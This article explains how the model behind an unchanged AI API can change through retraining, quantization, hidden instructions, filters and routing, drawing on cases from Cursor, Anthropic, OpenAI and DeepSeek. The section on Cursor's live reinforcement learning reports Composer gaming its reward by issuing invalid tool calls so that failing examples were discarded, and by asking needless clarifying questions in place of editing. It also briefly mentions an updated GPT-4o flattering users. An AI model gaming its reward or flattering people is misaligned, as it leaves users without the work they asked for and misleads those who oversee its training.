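# Static APIs and changing AI models: how to tell what is behind an unchanged interface

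## What a model API keeps fixed and what it leaves open

An application programming interface, or API, is a defined way for one program to send requests to another and receive answers, without seeing how the other program produces them. Software that relies on a large AI model usually reaches it through an API. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the customer's program exchanges text with it over the internet. Providers publish the required format for requests and answers and keep it steady for years. Every answer from OpenAI's service still carries an interface version dated 1 October 2020, according to OpenAI's *API Overview*, and Anthropic's *API versions* lists only three entries since January 2023. Both companies replaced the models behind those interfaces many times in the same years, so a steady interface is poor evidence that the model is the same as it was last month.

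### One request, from program to answer

A company might sort its customers' complaints automatically. A customer writes, "You took the payment twice, and now I can't log in to see the invoice." The company's program puts this message into a request, along with an instruction to sort it and a schema, a machine-readable description of the form the answer must have. Here the schema requires two fields, a category (billing, technical, account or other) and an urgency (low, normal or high).

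The program sends the request to an endpoint, a web address where the provider accepts a particular kind of request. A single endpoint often serves many models, so the request must also include a model identifier, the name that specifies which model should answer.

The customer sees none of the steps that follow. The provider checks the customer's access key, may add its own instructions before the customer's, may screen the text with a filter, and may choose among several models or machines. Software then cuts the text into tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic. The model's weights, which are numbers set during training, determine this arithmetic and ordinarily stay the same from one request to the next. As the ticket passes through the layers, it produces a pattern of internal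 activity. The learned representation is the pattern that training has led the model to form for such an input and that the model uses to do the task. If the model can distinguish a payment problem from a login problem, it is because training left it with different internal patterns for the two, not because an engineer wrote a rule to separate them.

The last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the arithmetic again, until the answer is complete. The company's program receives "billing" and "high", along with a request number and the name of a model. The served system is everything that helped produce those two words: the weights, the hidden instructions, the filters, the routing, the settings and the hardware. A provider can change any of these without changing the form of the request.

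### Why engineers hide the implementation

This kind of concealment is good practice in ordinary software. The classic argument for it is Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), which divides a small indexing program into parts in two ways. The program reads lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order.

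The first division followed the steps of the work: read, rotate, sort and print. Each part directly accessed a shared table in memory, so each depended on how the table stored its characters, and changing the storage meant changing every part. In the second division, only one part depended on how the lines were stored. The others called it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line nine, so a change of storage affected only that part. Parnas called the principle information hiding. Designers list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change and give each to a part that hides it from the rest, so that engineers can drastically change one part without changing the others.

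Besides hiding, the method requires a specification, a statement of what the hidden part must do, which Parnas had covered a few months earlier in *A technique for software module specification with examples*. The specification should be precise and complete enough for other people to write software that uses the part without further information, and it should contain as little else as possible. In the indexing program, a request for the third character of the second word of line nine has one right answer however the characters are stored, so anyone who rewrites the storage can test the new version against that answer.

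Parnas also thought it was a mistake to specify too much, and gave an example from his own design. He had fixed the order in which the rotations appeared, although the rest of the program only needed to find each rotation once and trace it back to its line. Fixing the order ruled out a version that produced the rotations in alphabetical order from the start. On this view, a good specification covers what the callers depend on and leaves everything else free.

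*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) gives a present-day example, the query optimizer, which is the part of a database that works out an efficient way to carry out each search. Engineers can rewrite it completely because its specification has a simple rule at its core, that the optimizer may affect how fast a search runs but must not affect what the search returns. Testers can check a replacement by running the same searches through the old and new versions and comparing the results.

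### Where the reasoning fails for a learned model

Model providers hide the model behind the interface and specify only the format of inputs and outputs. For any given version of its API, Anthropic commits to preserving existing input and output parameters, though it may add new ones. This commitment does not cover the content of the answers. OpenAI tries to avoid breaking changes to its API, client libraries and model families, but explicitly warns that prompting behaviour between snapshots, the fixed versions of a model, is "subject to change". It advises customers to specify a fixed version and run their own tests.

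Changes to the format are usually easy to notice. The version of Anthropic's interface dated 21 October 2026 removed the temperature setting, which controlled how much chance entered the choice of each token. Requests under that version that still include the setting return an error, which a developer would notice within minutes. The developer would get no such error if the model began to sort complaints differently.

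The format guarantee can be very strong. With the feature described in OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, an answer never lacks a required field or contains a category that isn't on the list, except when the model refuses or the answer is cut off for length. A common way to enforce such a schema is to block, at every step, each token that would break it. This works whatever the model's weights are, so even a network with random weights would return a valid category and urgency for every ticket. The guarantee therefore doesn't show whether the classifications are correct, and the same OpenAI guide warns that the outputs "can still contain mistakes". According to Stoica and colleagues, an output schema captures mostly the syntax of an answer and little of its meaning.

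Suppose the provider updates the model, and the new version labels the complaint about the double payment "account" and "normal". Both values are on the list, so the company's program accepts them without an error and sends the ticket to the people who reset passwords. The company may not notice the mistake until the customer writes again two weeks later, angrier, to ask for the money.

Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the served system returns answer *y* to ticket *x*. The schema sets this probability to zero for every *y* outside the valid set, which has 4 × 3 = 12 members here. It does not restrict how the probability is divided among those 12, so it allows 12^1000 ways to label a thousand tickets.

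In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) asked five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 to label texts as "toxic" or "non-toxic", using four wordings of the instruction, and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Two of the five were successive snapshots behind the single name gpt-3.5-turbo, so a developer who used that name moved from one to the other without changing any code. This switch could make one developer's program much less accurate and another's slightly more accurate, depending on the instruction each used. On a sample of 1,000 online comments, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest instruction but rose from 91.5% to 92.8% with a more detailed one.

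Ma and colleagues found that model updates change settled predictions as well as borderline ones. Across all the updates, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. To test how consistent the model had been on those items before the update, they ran each input twenty times with some randomness switched on. In 63.8% of the cases that went wrong, the model had given the same label every time. A company that checked only the tickets its model had labeled inconsistently would therefore have missed most of the new errors. However, a consistent label does not mean the case is clear to a human reader, and these models are old enough that the rates may be quite different now.

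The obstacle to specifying a model properly is deciding which answers are correct, rather than the element of chance in how it chooses tokens. Stoica and colleagues point out that engineers often specify random systems without ambiguity. For example, a queue can be described by its average rates of arrival and service, and statistical tests can check whether a real queue fits that description. A provider could in principle promise that a model will sort at least 95% of an agreed set of tickets correctly. But a general-purpose model serves thousands of companies, and each company must decide whether a double payment combined with a failed login counts as "billing".

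The company could write the missing specification into its own instruction, but only in part. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested this idea with 60 plausible requirements across three tasks. Models often met requirements that the prompt had left out, but they did so inconsistently, and this unrequested behaviour was more likely to degrade when the model changed. Putting every requirement into one prompt made performance worse, because the models had trouble following long and complex instructions. A working prompt therefore relies partly on undocumented behaviour of one particular model. In Parnas's terms, the callers have come to depend on something that the specification leaves free.

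A fixed API format hides changes to the model, but it is useful because it lets a customer move to a better model by changing one name in the request, or by changing nothing. The customer can also end up with a model that is worse for their task in the same way.

### Three things "the same model" can mean

People who say that two answers came from "the same model" may mean the same name, the same weights or the same behaviour. The distinction seldom matters to callers of ordinary software with a full specification, but it matters with a model API because any one of the three can stay the same while the others change.

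The model name is the easiest detail to compare, but it is the weakest evidence of what is behind the interface. Some names are aliases, which a provider may later point to a different model. OpenAI states in its *Changelog* that it will regularly update the model underneath the name chat-latest, and it did so on 7 October 2026. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces the name deepseek-chat, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. The model name returned with each answer is also inconclusive, because it is the provider's own claim and no public mechanism lets a customer check it against the weights, hidden instructions and filters in use.

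Two models have the same weights if every number matches. Someone with both files can check this in seconds, but this is not possible with only an API. Models with the same weights may still give different answers, because the weights are only one part of the served system. Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same GPT-5 model behaves differently in the two places, as Abraham and Bucknall note. They also compared two companies that host gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone may download. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs the model, but Groq does not, so customers cannot tell whether the two services use the same precision.

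Most users care mainly about sameness of behaviour, which is the hardest of the three to define and verify. It is relative to a range of inputs and a tolerance. For the ticket sorter, an old and a new system behave the same if *P*(*y* | *x*) differs by no more than an agreed amount across the kinds of ticket the company receives. Two systems could meet that standard and still differ on medical questions or on tickets in Portuguese. They could also agree in their answers while having quite different learned representations, which nobody can examine without access to the model's internals. A test covers a finite number of inputs, so any conclusion about other inputs is an inference.

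Which of the three matters depends on what the user needs. The developer of the ticket sorter needs stable behaviour on tickets, whether or not the weights change. A researcher who publishes a score for a named model needs others to be able to use the same weights with the same settings, or they cannot repeat the result. Abraham and Bucknall observe that setting the temperature to zero or fixing the random seed reduces variation within one snapshot but does not keep that snapshot in service.

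Auditors and regulators use test results as evidence about a system in public use, so they also need a way to link the system that someone tested to the one that now answers. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, criticised model cards, the standard short documents that report a model's performance, for assuming that measurements taken at one time support general conclusions about a system. Their example was BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that combined several models with safety classifiers, so each component's performance depended on the others. Separate cards for each component would not have given a policymaker a usable explanation of why the whole system had failed. A similar problem arises between products from a single provider. Abraham and Bucknall warn that a regulator who tests a company's public chatbot cannot reliably infer how the company has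 configured the API on which other businesses build, even if both carry the same model family name.

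## List what can change behind the interface

Abraham and Bucknall sort the parts of a served AI system that can change into three layers. The model layer is the weights, which a provider can alter by further training, distillation or quantization. The system layer is what the provider puts around the weights, such as hidden instructions, filters, search, tools, routing and limits on computation. The surface layer is the product through which people reach the model. It covers differences between a company's chatbot and its API, as well as switches from one model to another during a conversation.

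Abraham and Bucknall count a change to any of the three layers as a silent update if it materially affects what users get and the provider does not disclose it with a named version and a date. An unannounced change to a safety filter can therefore count even if the model's weights stay the same, while a complete retraining does not count if the provider gives it a version number and a dated release note. They add that current rules mostly concern the model layer, although many changes happen in the system around it.

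### What each change does to the model

Let *θ* stand for the weights and *z* for all the text the model reads, including hidden instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, retrieved documents and the customer's message. The internal pattern is then a function *h*(*z*; *θ*). Further training changes *θ*, so the same text produces a different pattern. The pattern also changes when a new hidden instruction changes *z*, even if the weights stay the same. Either change could turn the label on the complaint about the double payment from "billing" to "account", and the customer could not tell from the label which one had happened.

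| Layer | Change | Weights | Internal pattern for the same request | What a user may notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Further training | Change | Changes, by an unknown amount | Different answers, manner or skills |
| Model | Distillation (training one model to copy another) | A new set | The new model's own | Faster or cheaper answers, weaker on rare cases |
| Model | Quantization (storing numbers with fewer digits) | The same, but coarser | Shifts slightly | More speed, and an occasional different answer |
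| System | Hidden instructions | Same | Changes with the text | Different tone, length or accuracy |
| System | Retrieval and tools | Same | Changes with the material supplied | Different facts, or a task that no longer works |
| System | Filters | Same | Same, if the request reaches the model | Refusals or missing text |
| System | Routing | Another model's | Another model's | Uneven quality on similar requests |
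| System | Reasoning effort | Same | Diverges as the model writes more or less thinking | Different speed, cost and depth |
| System | Tokenizer (the rule that cuts text into tokens) | Usually change to match | Changes | Different token counts and bills |
| Surface | Chatbot against API | Same or different | Depends on which parts differ | Different answers under one model name |
| Surface | Substitution during a conversation | Another model's | Another model's | A change of manner partway through |

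One round of further training may alter a model's weights very little. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model with about a trillion weights, made by Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming tool. Cursor trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each step could adjust any of the weights, but the compressed difference between one version and the next was only a few gigabytes, roughly one percent of the approximately 520 gigabytes the full set would fill even at half a byte per weight. Such steps add up, and after further training on code and then reinforcement learning, Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor started from.

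Distillation usually trains a smaller model to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one. The smaller model forms its own representations, so it may match the original on common requests but differ on unusual ones. Cursor used a more limited form of distillation in Composer 2, training extra layers to predict the main model's own probabilities. These layers propose several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them together. If the check is exact, the extra layers speed up the answers without changing their content, so a change in the weights doesn't prove a change in behaviour.

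Quantization has less predictable effects. In NVFP4, a number format that Cursor adapted for Composer 2, each number is stored as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, and sixteen neighbouring numbers share a scale. On that scale, 2.4 becomes 2 and 2.6 becomes 3. Most of these rounding errors have little effect, but some change the result when two options score almost equally. Composer 2 uses only about 32 billion of its weights for each token, and a small part of the model selects which groups of weights to use. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* warns that small numerical differences between the training software and the serving software can lead to different selections for the same token. Cursor dealt with this by having the serving software record each selection and making the training software follow it, but a customer who suspects that a provider has changed its number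 format has no such record to check.

### The system around the weights

A model's score can change about as much with the surrounding software as with further training. Kimi K2.5's developer reported 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of repairing real software in several programming languages. Cursor got 65.1% from the same model in its own harness, the software that supplies a model with instructions, tools and a record of the work so far. Composer 2, which Cursor made by training Kimi K2.5 further, scored 73.7% in Cursor's harness. The further training therefore raised the score by 8.6 points, while the two companies' scores for the original Kimi model differed by 7.9 points. The harness may not explain that whole difference, since the companies may also have used other settings, but someone who recorded only the model's name could not explain any of it.

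Filters can also lower a score without any change in what the model can do. When Cursor ran OpenAI's models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, OpenAI's safety filters blocked five tasks given to GPT-5.4 and three given to GPT-5.3 Codex, and Cursor counted each one as a failure. If OpenAI loosened the filters, the scores could rise with the same weights.

Routing is harder to follow because one name may stand for a changing group of models. Cursor's Auto mode, for example, chooses a model according to the task and the current load, and may send a request to Composer, Claude, Gemini or another model, according to a reply in the company's forum thread *Is auto the same as composer?* Another thread, *Which models are behind Cursor Auto mode?*, adds that the available models depend on the customer's plan and on capacity, and change over time. A customer in that thread had noticed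 Composer 2.5 answering difficult requests that Claude Opus used to answer. Cursor replied that it does not publish the routing thresholds and asked for request numbers to investigate. In *Why does Cursor still have an 'Auto' model?*, a user objected that Auto does not reveal which model it has chosen, so they would not use it to write code.

The surface layer overlaps with the other two. Instructions that a provider adds only to its chatbot are a system change that affects one product, but the inventory should list them separately because a tester who examines only the API will miss them. It should also list faults, which can make answers worse even when nobody has decided to change the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes a spell of poor answers in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs.

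### Composer, a model retrained on live use

Most companies train a model, release it and leave its weights unchanged until the next release. Cursor departed from this with Tab, the feature of its editor that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and each accepted or ignored suggestion gave a little evidence of its quality. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how the company used that evidence to train the model.

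Their simplified example assumes that Tab should show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive only when *p* exceeds 0.25. Training that raises the average reward therefore pushes the model to stay silent when a suggestion would probably annoy the programmer. Nobody has to write a separate rule for silence.

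The training method is a policy gradient, which adjusts the weights in the direction that should raise the expected reward *J*. In its standard form the direction is

∇*J*(*θ*) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*; *θ*)],

where *s* is the state of the code, *a* is what the model does, *R* is the reward and *π* is the probability that the model with weights *θ* does it. The average E runs over actions by the current model. As soon as the weights change, the old records describe what a previous model did, and the estimate becomes less reliable. Cursor therefore had to release each new version to users to collect suitable data for the next one. For Tab, a round of release and collection took between one and a half and two hours.

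The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, a programmer who used to accept 100 suggestions would now accept about 101 (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Nearly all the gain came from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that a company can simulate the computer a coding model works on well, but simulating the user is much harder. Training on data from real users removes the errors that come from simulating them.

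The loop might begin when a developer asks Composer to put the dates on an invoice into European order. Composer edits two files. The developer keeps one edit, undoes the other and types, "No, now the totals are wrong." The editor records such reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint (the model's current weights) and converts the reactions into rewards. It then uses the rewards to adjust all the weights, which produces a new checkpoint. Cursor tests this checkpoint, including on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the new checkpoint to users and starts the next round.

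The cycle took about five hours. At that pace, a developer could use four or five versions of Composer in a day and more than thirty in a week, all under the same name. Since Cursor served these checkpoints behind Auto, the router could also send two similar requests to different models.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users over the same period. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before an answer fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues report no sample sizes or margins of error. The figures on edits and complaints measure the kind of user reaction that the training rewards, so they are better evidence that the training achieved its aim than that the code was more often correct. Programmers would have noticed the shorter wait.

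#### What the rewards encouraged by mistake

The training also had the unintended effect of making Composer issue more invalid tool calls on hard tasks. Tool calls are commands to read a file or run a program, and Cursor at first discarded any example that contained an invalid one. When Composer would probably fail a task, its expected reward was negative, but an invalid call removed the example from the data and so avoided the penalty. Tab can similarly avoid a likely penalty by making no suggestion, which earns zero, but Cursor intended that option and had overlooked this one. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping invalid calls in the data and scoring them as failures.

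Another fault was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer lost nothing for code it had not written, so when an edit was risky, asking the user a clarifying question was safer. Some questions are useful, because a programmer's request may be ambiguous, but nothing in the reward made Composer stop asking and start editing. Jackson and colleagues observe that, without intervention, the share of answers containing edits would have fallen steeply. The team caught the trend by monitoring that share, and changed the reward to stabilise it. Since the data came from checkpoints already in service, users must have met some of this odd hesitancy before the fix.

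Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are riskier in live training but also easier to expose. A model that games the scoring in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work does not get done. The argument holds for faults that users notice quickly, but Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a security flaw that stayed hidden for six months would earn the same reward as sound code. User approval can also reward the wrong behavior, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an updated GPT-4o began flattering people.

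Cursor's pre-release tests offer some protection against this, but only for the faults they cover. While training Composer 2, the company ran its tests with a fixed version of its editor and servers, so a difference between two checkpoints was more likely to come from the weights than from the surrounding software. Customers normally cannot keep the editor and servers fixed.

Cursor has since changed in other ways. SpaceX bought it in 2026, and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 30 November that the tool is now called Grok Build but keeps its agent harness. A monitor's record that lists the tool only as "Cursor" would now be out of date, even for the parts that haven't changed.

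### Claude Code in spring 2026

Composer's weights changed under a fixed name, but the software around a model can also change while its weights stay the same. This happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs on the developer's computer, assembles requests from the developer's messages and its own instructions, and sends them to Anthropic's API. In the spring of 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. A senior AI executive at AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks" (Fortune, 2026), and some customers cancelled their subscriptions.

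Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

**The default reasoning effort.** When Anthropic added Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. The model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests showed that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits on most tasks, so on 4 March Anthropic made medium the default for Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6. A dialog in the program explained the change, and users could switch back, but most stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. It then set the default to extra high for the newer Opus 4.7 and to high for every other model.

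**The lost reasoning.** Claude writes out its reasoning as it works, and Claude Code normally sends that text back with every later request, so the model has a record of why it edited one file and left another alone. The servers also cache the text they have already processed so that the next request costs less, but the cache expires after a period of inactivity. On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant for developers who returned to a session after more than an hour away. Since the servers would have to process the whole conversation again anyway, Claude Code would drop the old reasoning once to shorten the request.

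After a break in a session, a bug removed Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of that session. If a developer came back from lunch and asked for another correction, Claude could still see that it had edited the login page that morning, but not why. After the next message, the reasoning behind the new correction was gone too. The weights and the visible conversation were intact, but each new request lacked some of the reasoning behind earlier decisions. Users found Claude forgetful and repetitive, and it chose odd tools. The removals also kept changing the text, so it no longer matched the cached copy. Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than they expected.

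The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and Anthropic's own daily use. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them changed how reasoning was displayed, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

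**The instruction to be brief.** Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. When Anthropic released it on 16 April, it also added a hidden instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal tests had shown no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests and removed lines from the hidden instructions to see what effect each had. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction, which Sonnet 4.6 had also received, on 20 April.

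The dates help explain why the complaints seemed inconsistent. From 26 March to 7 April, a user might have had both medium effort and the caching bug, or only one, depending on their settings and whether they took long breaks. Between 10 and 16 April, the current version of the program had none of the three problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) also reported that the symptoms varied with the time of use and the features people relied on. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these tools closely, concluded that the complaints were justified and that the harness, not the models, was at fault.

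According to Anthropic, "The API was not impacted." The problems came from the different settings and text that Claude Code had been sending to the API, so a developer who called Opus 4.6 directly, with their own instructions and effort setting, would not have met them. A monitor that sent identical questions straight to the API throughout March and April could have detected no change while Claude Code's users were rightly complaining. Likewise, bad results in Claude Code did not mean that the API had deteriorated. But the changes also reached the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on top of Anthropic's models, so they affected some developers who built their own products.

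Only some of these were changes that Anthropic knew about and did not disclose. It told users in the program itself that effort was lower, and it could not have announced the caching bug when it began because it did not know about it. Anthropic promised to test later changes to the hidden instructions on each supported model and to examine what each line contributes. It will also put changes that might reduce intelligence through a trial period and a gradual release, and more of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

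### Why providers change served systems

Some changes are repairs that customers would want, such as Anthropic fixing the caching bug that affected Claude Code or Cursor replacing a checkpoint that issued broken tool calls. Safety problems also need repairs. If people discover a wording that gets dangerous instructions out of a model, the provider can add a filter or a hidden instruction much sooner than it can train and test new weights. Such a filter can also block innocent requests, as the refused Terminal-Bench tasks show.

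Providers also replace models to improve capability. Composer 1.5 scored 44.2% on CursorBench and Composer 2 scored 61.3%, so a programmer who kept the older model for stability would have missed a large improvement. Gains of this size are the best argument for letting a provider replace a model without asking every customer to rewrite their software.

Providers make many of the less visible changes to cut costs and speed up responses. Quantization, caching, lower effort and routing all reduce the computation needed for an answer, and providers may pass some of the saving on to customers. GitHub offers a 10% discount on its usual usage charge to programmers who let its coding agent choose the model, and exempts them from weekly rate limits (*Copilot cloud agent supports auto model selection*, 2026). GitHub bases the choice on system health as well as model performance, so server load can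 affect which model does the work. Anthropic took a stricter position in its 2025 postmortem, stating that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

Maier (2026), in *Turning AI Into Light Bulbs*, is more critical of such savings. He compares Claude Code's medium effort with the thousand-hour limit that the Phoebus cartel of lamp makers put on light bulbs in the 1920s. The limit had a sound engineering argument, since a hotter filament gives more light for the same power but burns out sooner. Maier objects that the sellers chose this tradeoff in their own interest and did not tell buyers there had been a choice. He argues that Anthropic likewise reduced the computation in a product people had already bought, while keeping the same name and price.

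Anthropic does have the incentive he describes, because a subscriber pays a fixed fee and every token of reasoning that Claude Code leaves out saves Anthropic money. It also leaves the subscriber with more of their usage allowance, which was one of Anthropic's stated reasons. Maier points out that a Claude Code maintainer, replying to complaints on 6 April, said the company would test high effort as the default for Teams and Enterprise customers, who have more expensive contracts.

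But the comparison with the cartel is weak on disclosure, because Anthropic explained the new default in the program and users could restore high effort with a single command. Anthropic restored it for everyone the day after the maintainer's reply. Most users had stayed on medium, but that is weak evidence of what they wanted, since some may have preferred the shorter wait and others may never have looked at the setting. Maier's complaint about undisclosed choices applies better to the word limits of 16 April, which were in Claude Code's hidden instructions and had no comparable setting for users to adjust.

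## Establish which version is served and which evaluation describes it

A customer who gets worse answers in June than in May needs to know which version of the model the provider served each month. An auditor needs to know whether the safety tests the provider published in May apply to the version it serves in June. The model name in the request helps with both only if the provider uses that name for only one version.

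### Aliases, snapshots and pinning

A model name may be an alias, which the provider can point to a new version, or a snapshot identifier, which the provider promises to keep on the same version. Customers pin a version by using its snapshot identifier in their requests.

OpenAI's API, for example, accepts both gpt-5, an alias, and gpt-5-2025-08-07, a snapshot. If the company that sorts complaints uses the alias, a new version of GPT-5 may start sorting its tickets overnight. If it pins the snapshot, the version should stay the same until OpenAI retires it, which gives the company time to test a new version before adopting it. Once OpenAI retires the snapshot, requests to it fail and the company has to choose a replacement.

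It is hard to tell an alias from a snapshot by name alone. On the model page *GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI promises that snapshots "lock in a specific version of the model". In August 2026 the page listed only one snapshot, gpt-5.6-sol, which is also the model's ordinary name. A customer who pins that name must trust OpenAI never to put a revised model under it, because the name has no date that would reveal the change. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic has also used undated names for fixed versions since its Claude 4.6 models, but elsewhere in the same paper they give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias. Customers should look up each name in the provider's documentation before relying on it.

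In June 2023, when many users suspected that OpenAI's models had become worse, Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI replied that the API did not change without notice and that "the models are static there". Willison (2023) pointed out that the reply did not cover ChatGPT. In its current documentation, OpenAI promises consistency only to customers who use a snapshot. OpenAI does not specify which parts of the served system a snapshot locks, so a customer cannot tell whether a new safety filter would break the promise.

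Customers have other ways to pin a version when a model's weights are downloadable. In early September 2026, DeepSeek's own API offered its larger model only under the undated name deepseek-v4-pro. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* matched that name to the release DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 but listed no dated name for customers to request. The chip maker NVIDIA hosts the same release under a dated name, as its page *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* shows. A customer with enough hardware can also run a saved copy of the weights.

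Another host may keep a closed model available after its developer has retired it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired one of its models eleven months before Bedrock was due to do so. A researcher who needs to repeat an old experiment can use the model on the other host during that time, but the host may apply its own filters and settings.

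### What to record with each request

Customers need to start keeping records before they suspect a change, because they usually cannot recover the missing details afterwards. This invented record for the ticket sorter covers the main ones:

| Detail | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 14 June 2026, 09:12 UTC | Match the answer to the provider's change log |
| Company and endpoint | OpenAI's own API | Separate one host's filters and settings from another's |
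| Identifier sent | gpt-5 | Show what the program requested |
| Identifier returned | gpt-5-2025-08-07 | Show which snapshot the provider reports |
| Software versions | Interface version, client library | Trace changes in the surrounding software |
| Full input | Instruction, schema and ticket | Rule out the customer's own edits |
| Settings | Reasoning effort: medium | Rule out a new default |
| Fingerprint, if any | A short code | Notice a new configuration |
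| Request number | The provider's reference | Let the provider investigate |
| Tokens and charge | 212 in, 9 out | Notice a new tokenizer, longer reasoning or a different price |

The customer should record both the identifier sent and the identifier returned, because a provider that receives an alias often returns the name of a specific snapshot with the response. If the program sends gpt-5 throughout the year and the date in the returned name changes in August, the log shows when the alias moved to a new snapshot. The returned name is still only the provider's report of which model it ran.

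It is also safer to state every setting in the request, even when the default would do. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has six levels of reasoning effort, from none to max, and uses medium if the request does not specify one. If that default changed, as Anthropic's did in Claude Code, a log of requests that leave out the setting would look the same before and after the change.

Some APIs also return a system fingerprint, a short code for the configuration that produced the answer. If the code changes, the provider has probably changed something, though it may only be the server software. An unchanged code is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the provider decides which parts of the system the code covers.

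Customers should save dated copies of the provider's documentation along with the log, because providers overwrite their pages. When Abraham and Bucknall found that a page had changed or lacked detail, they used Internet Archive copies from one, three, six and twelve months before their scoring date.

### What temperature zero and a seed control

Many developers try to make a model's answers repeatable by setting the temperature to zero or fixing a seed. Both settings affect how the software chooses a token after the model has scored the candidates. If *s*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is

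*P*(*i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*).

A lower temperature gives the highest-scoring token a larger share of the probability. At zero the formula doesn't work, so the software just picks that token. A seed fixes the pseudorandom numbers the software uses to draw tokens, without changing their probabilities.

Suppose the model gives "billing" a probability of 0.60 and "account" 0.40, and the software chooses "billing" whenever its random number is below 0.60. With a seed that produces 0.55, the answer is always "billing". The provider then retrains the model, and the probability of "billing" falls to 0.52. The same seed now gives "account", because 0.55 is above the new cutoff. Two other tests would miss the change. A seed that produces 0.30 gives "billing" both before and after retraining, and so does temperature zero, because "billing" is still the more likely label.

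Answers can also differ when the model has not changed. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a busy server may not use the same order for every request. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this difference can change which one ranks first. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin tried thousands of short inputs on commercial APIs and easily found some that did not always produce the same first token at temperature zero. A single different answer is therefore poor evidence of an update. The customer would have to repeat the request and compare how often each answer appears, as statistical methods for detecting changes do.

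### Names that moved to other models

DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) gives an unusually complete history of one alias. These are the ten releases that the company put behind deepseek-chat, with the number of days before the next one replaced it:

| Date | Release behind deepseek-chat | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | 42 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | 69 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | 96 |
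| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | 16 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | 88 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | 150 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | 32 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | 7 |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 63 |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | 144 |

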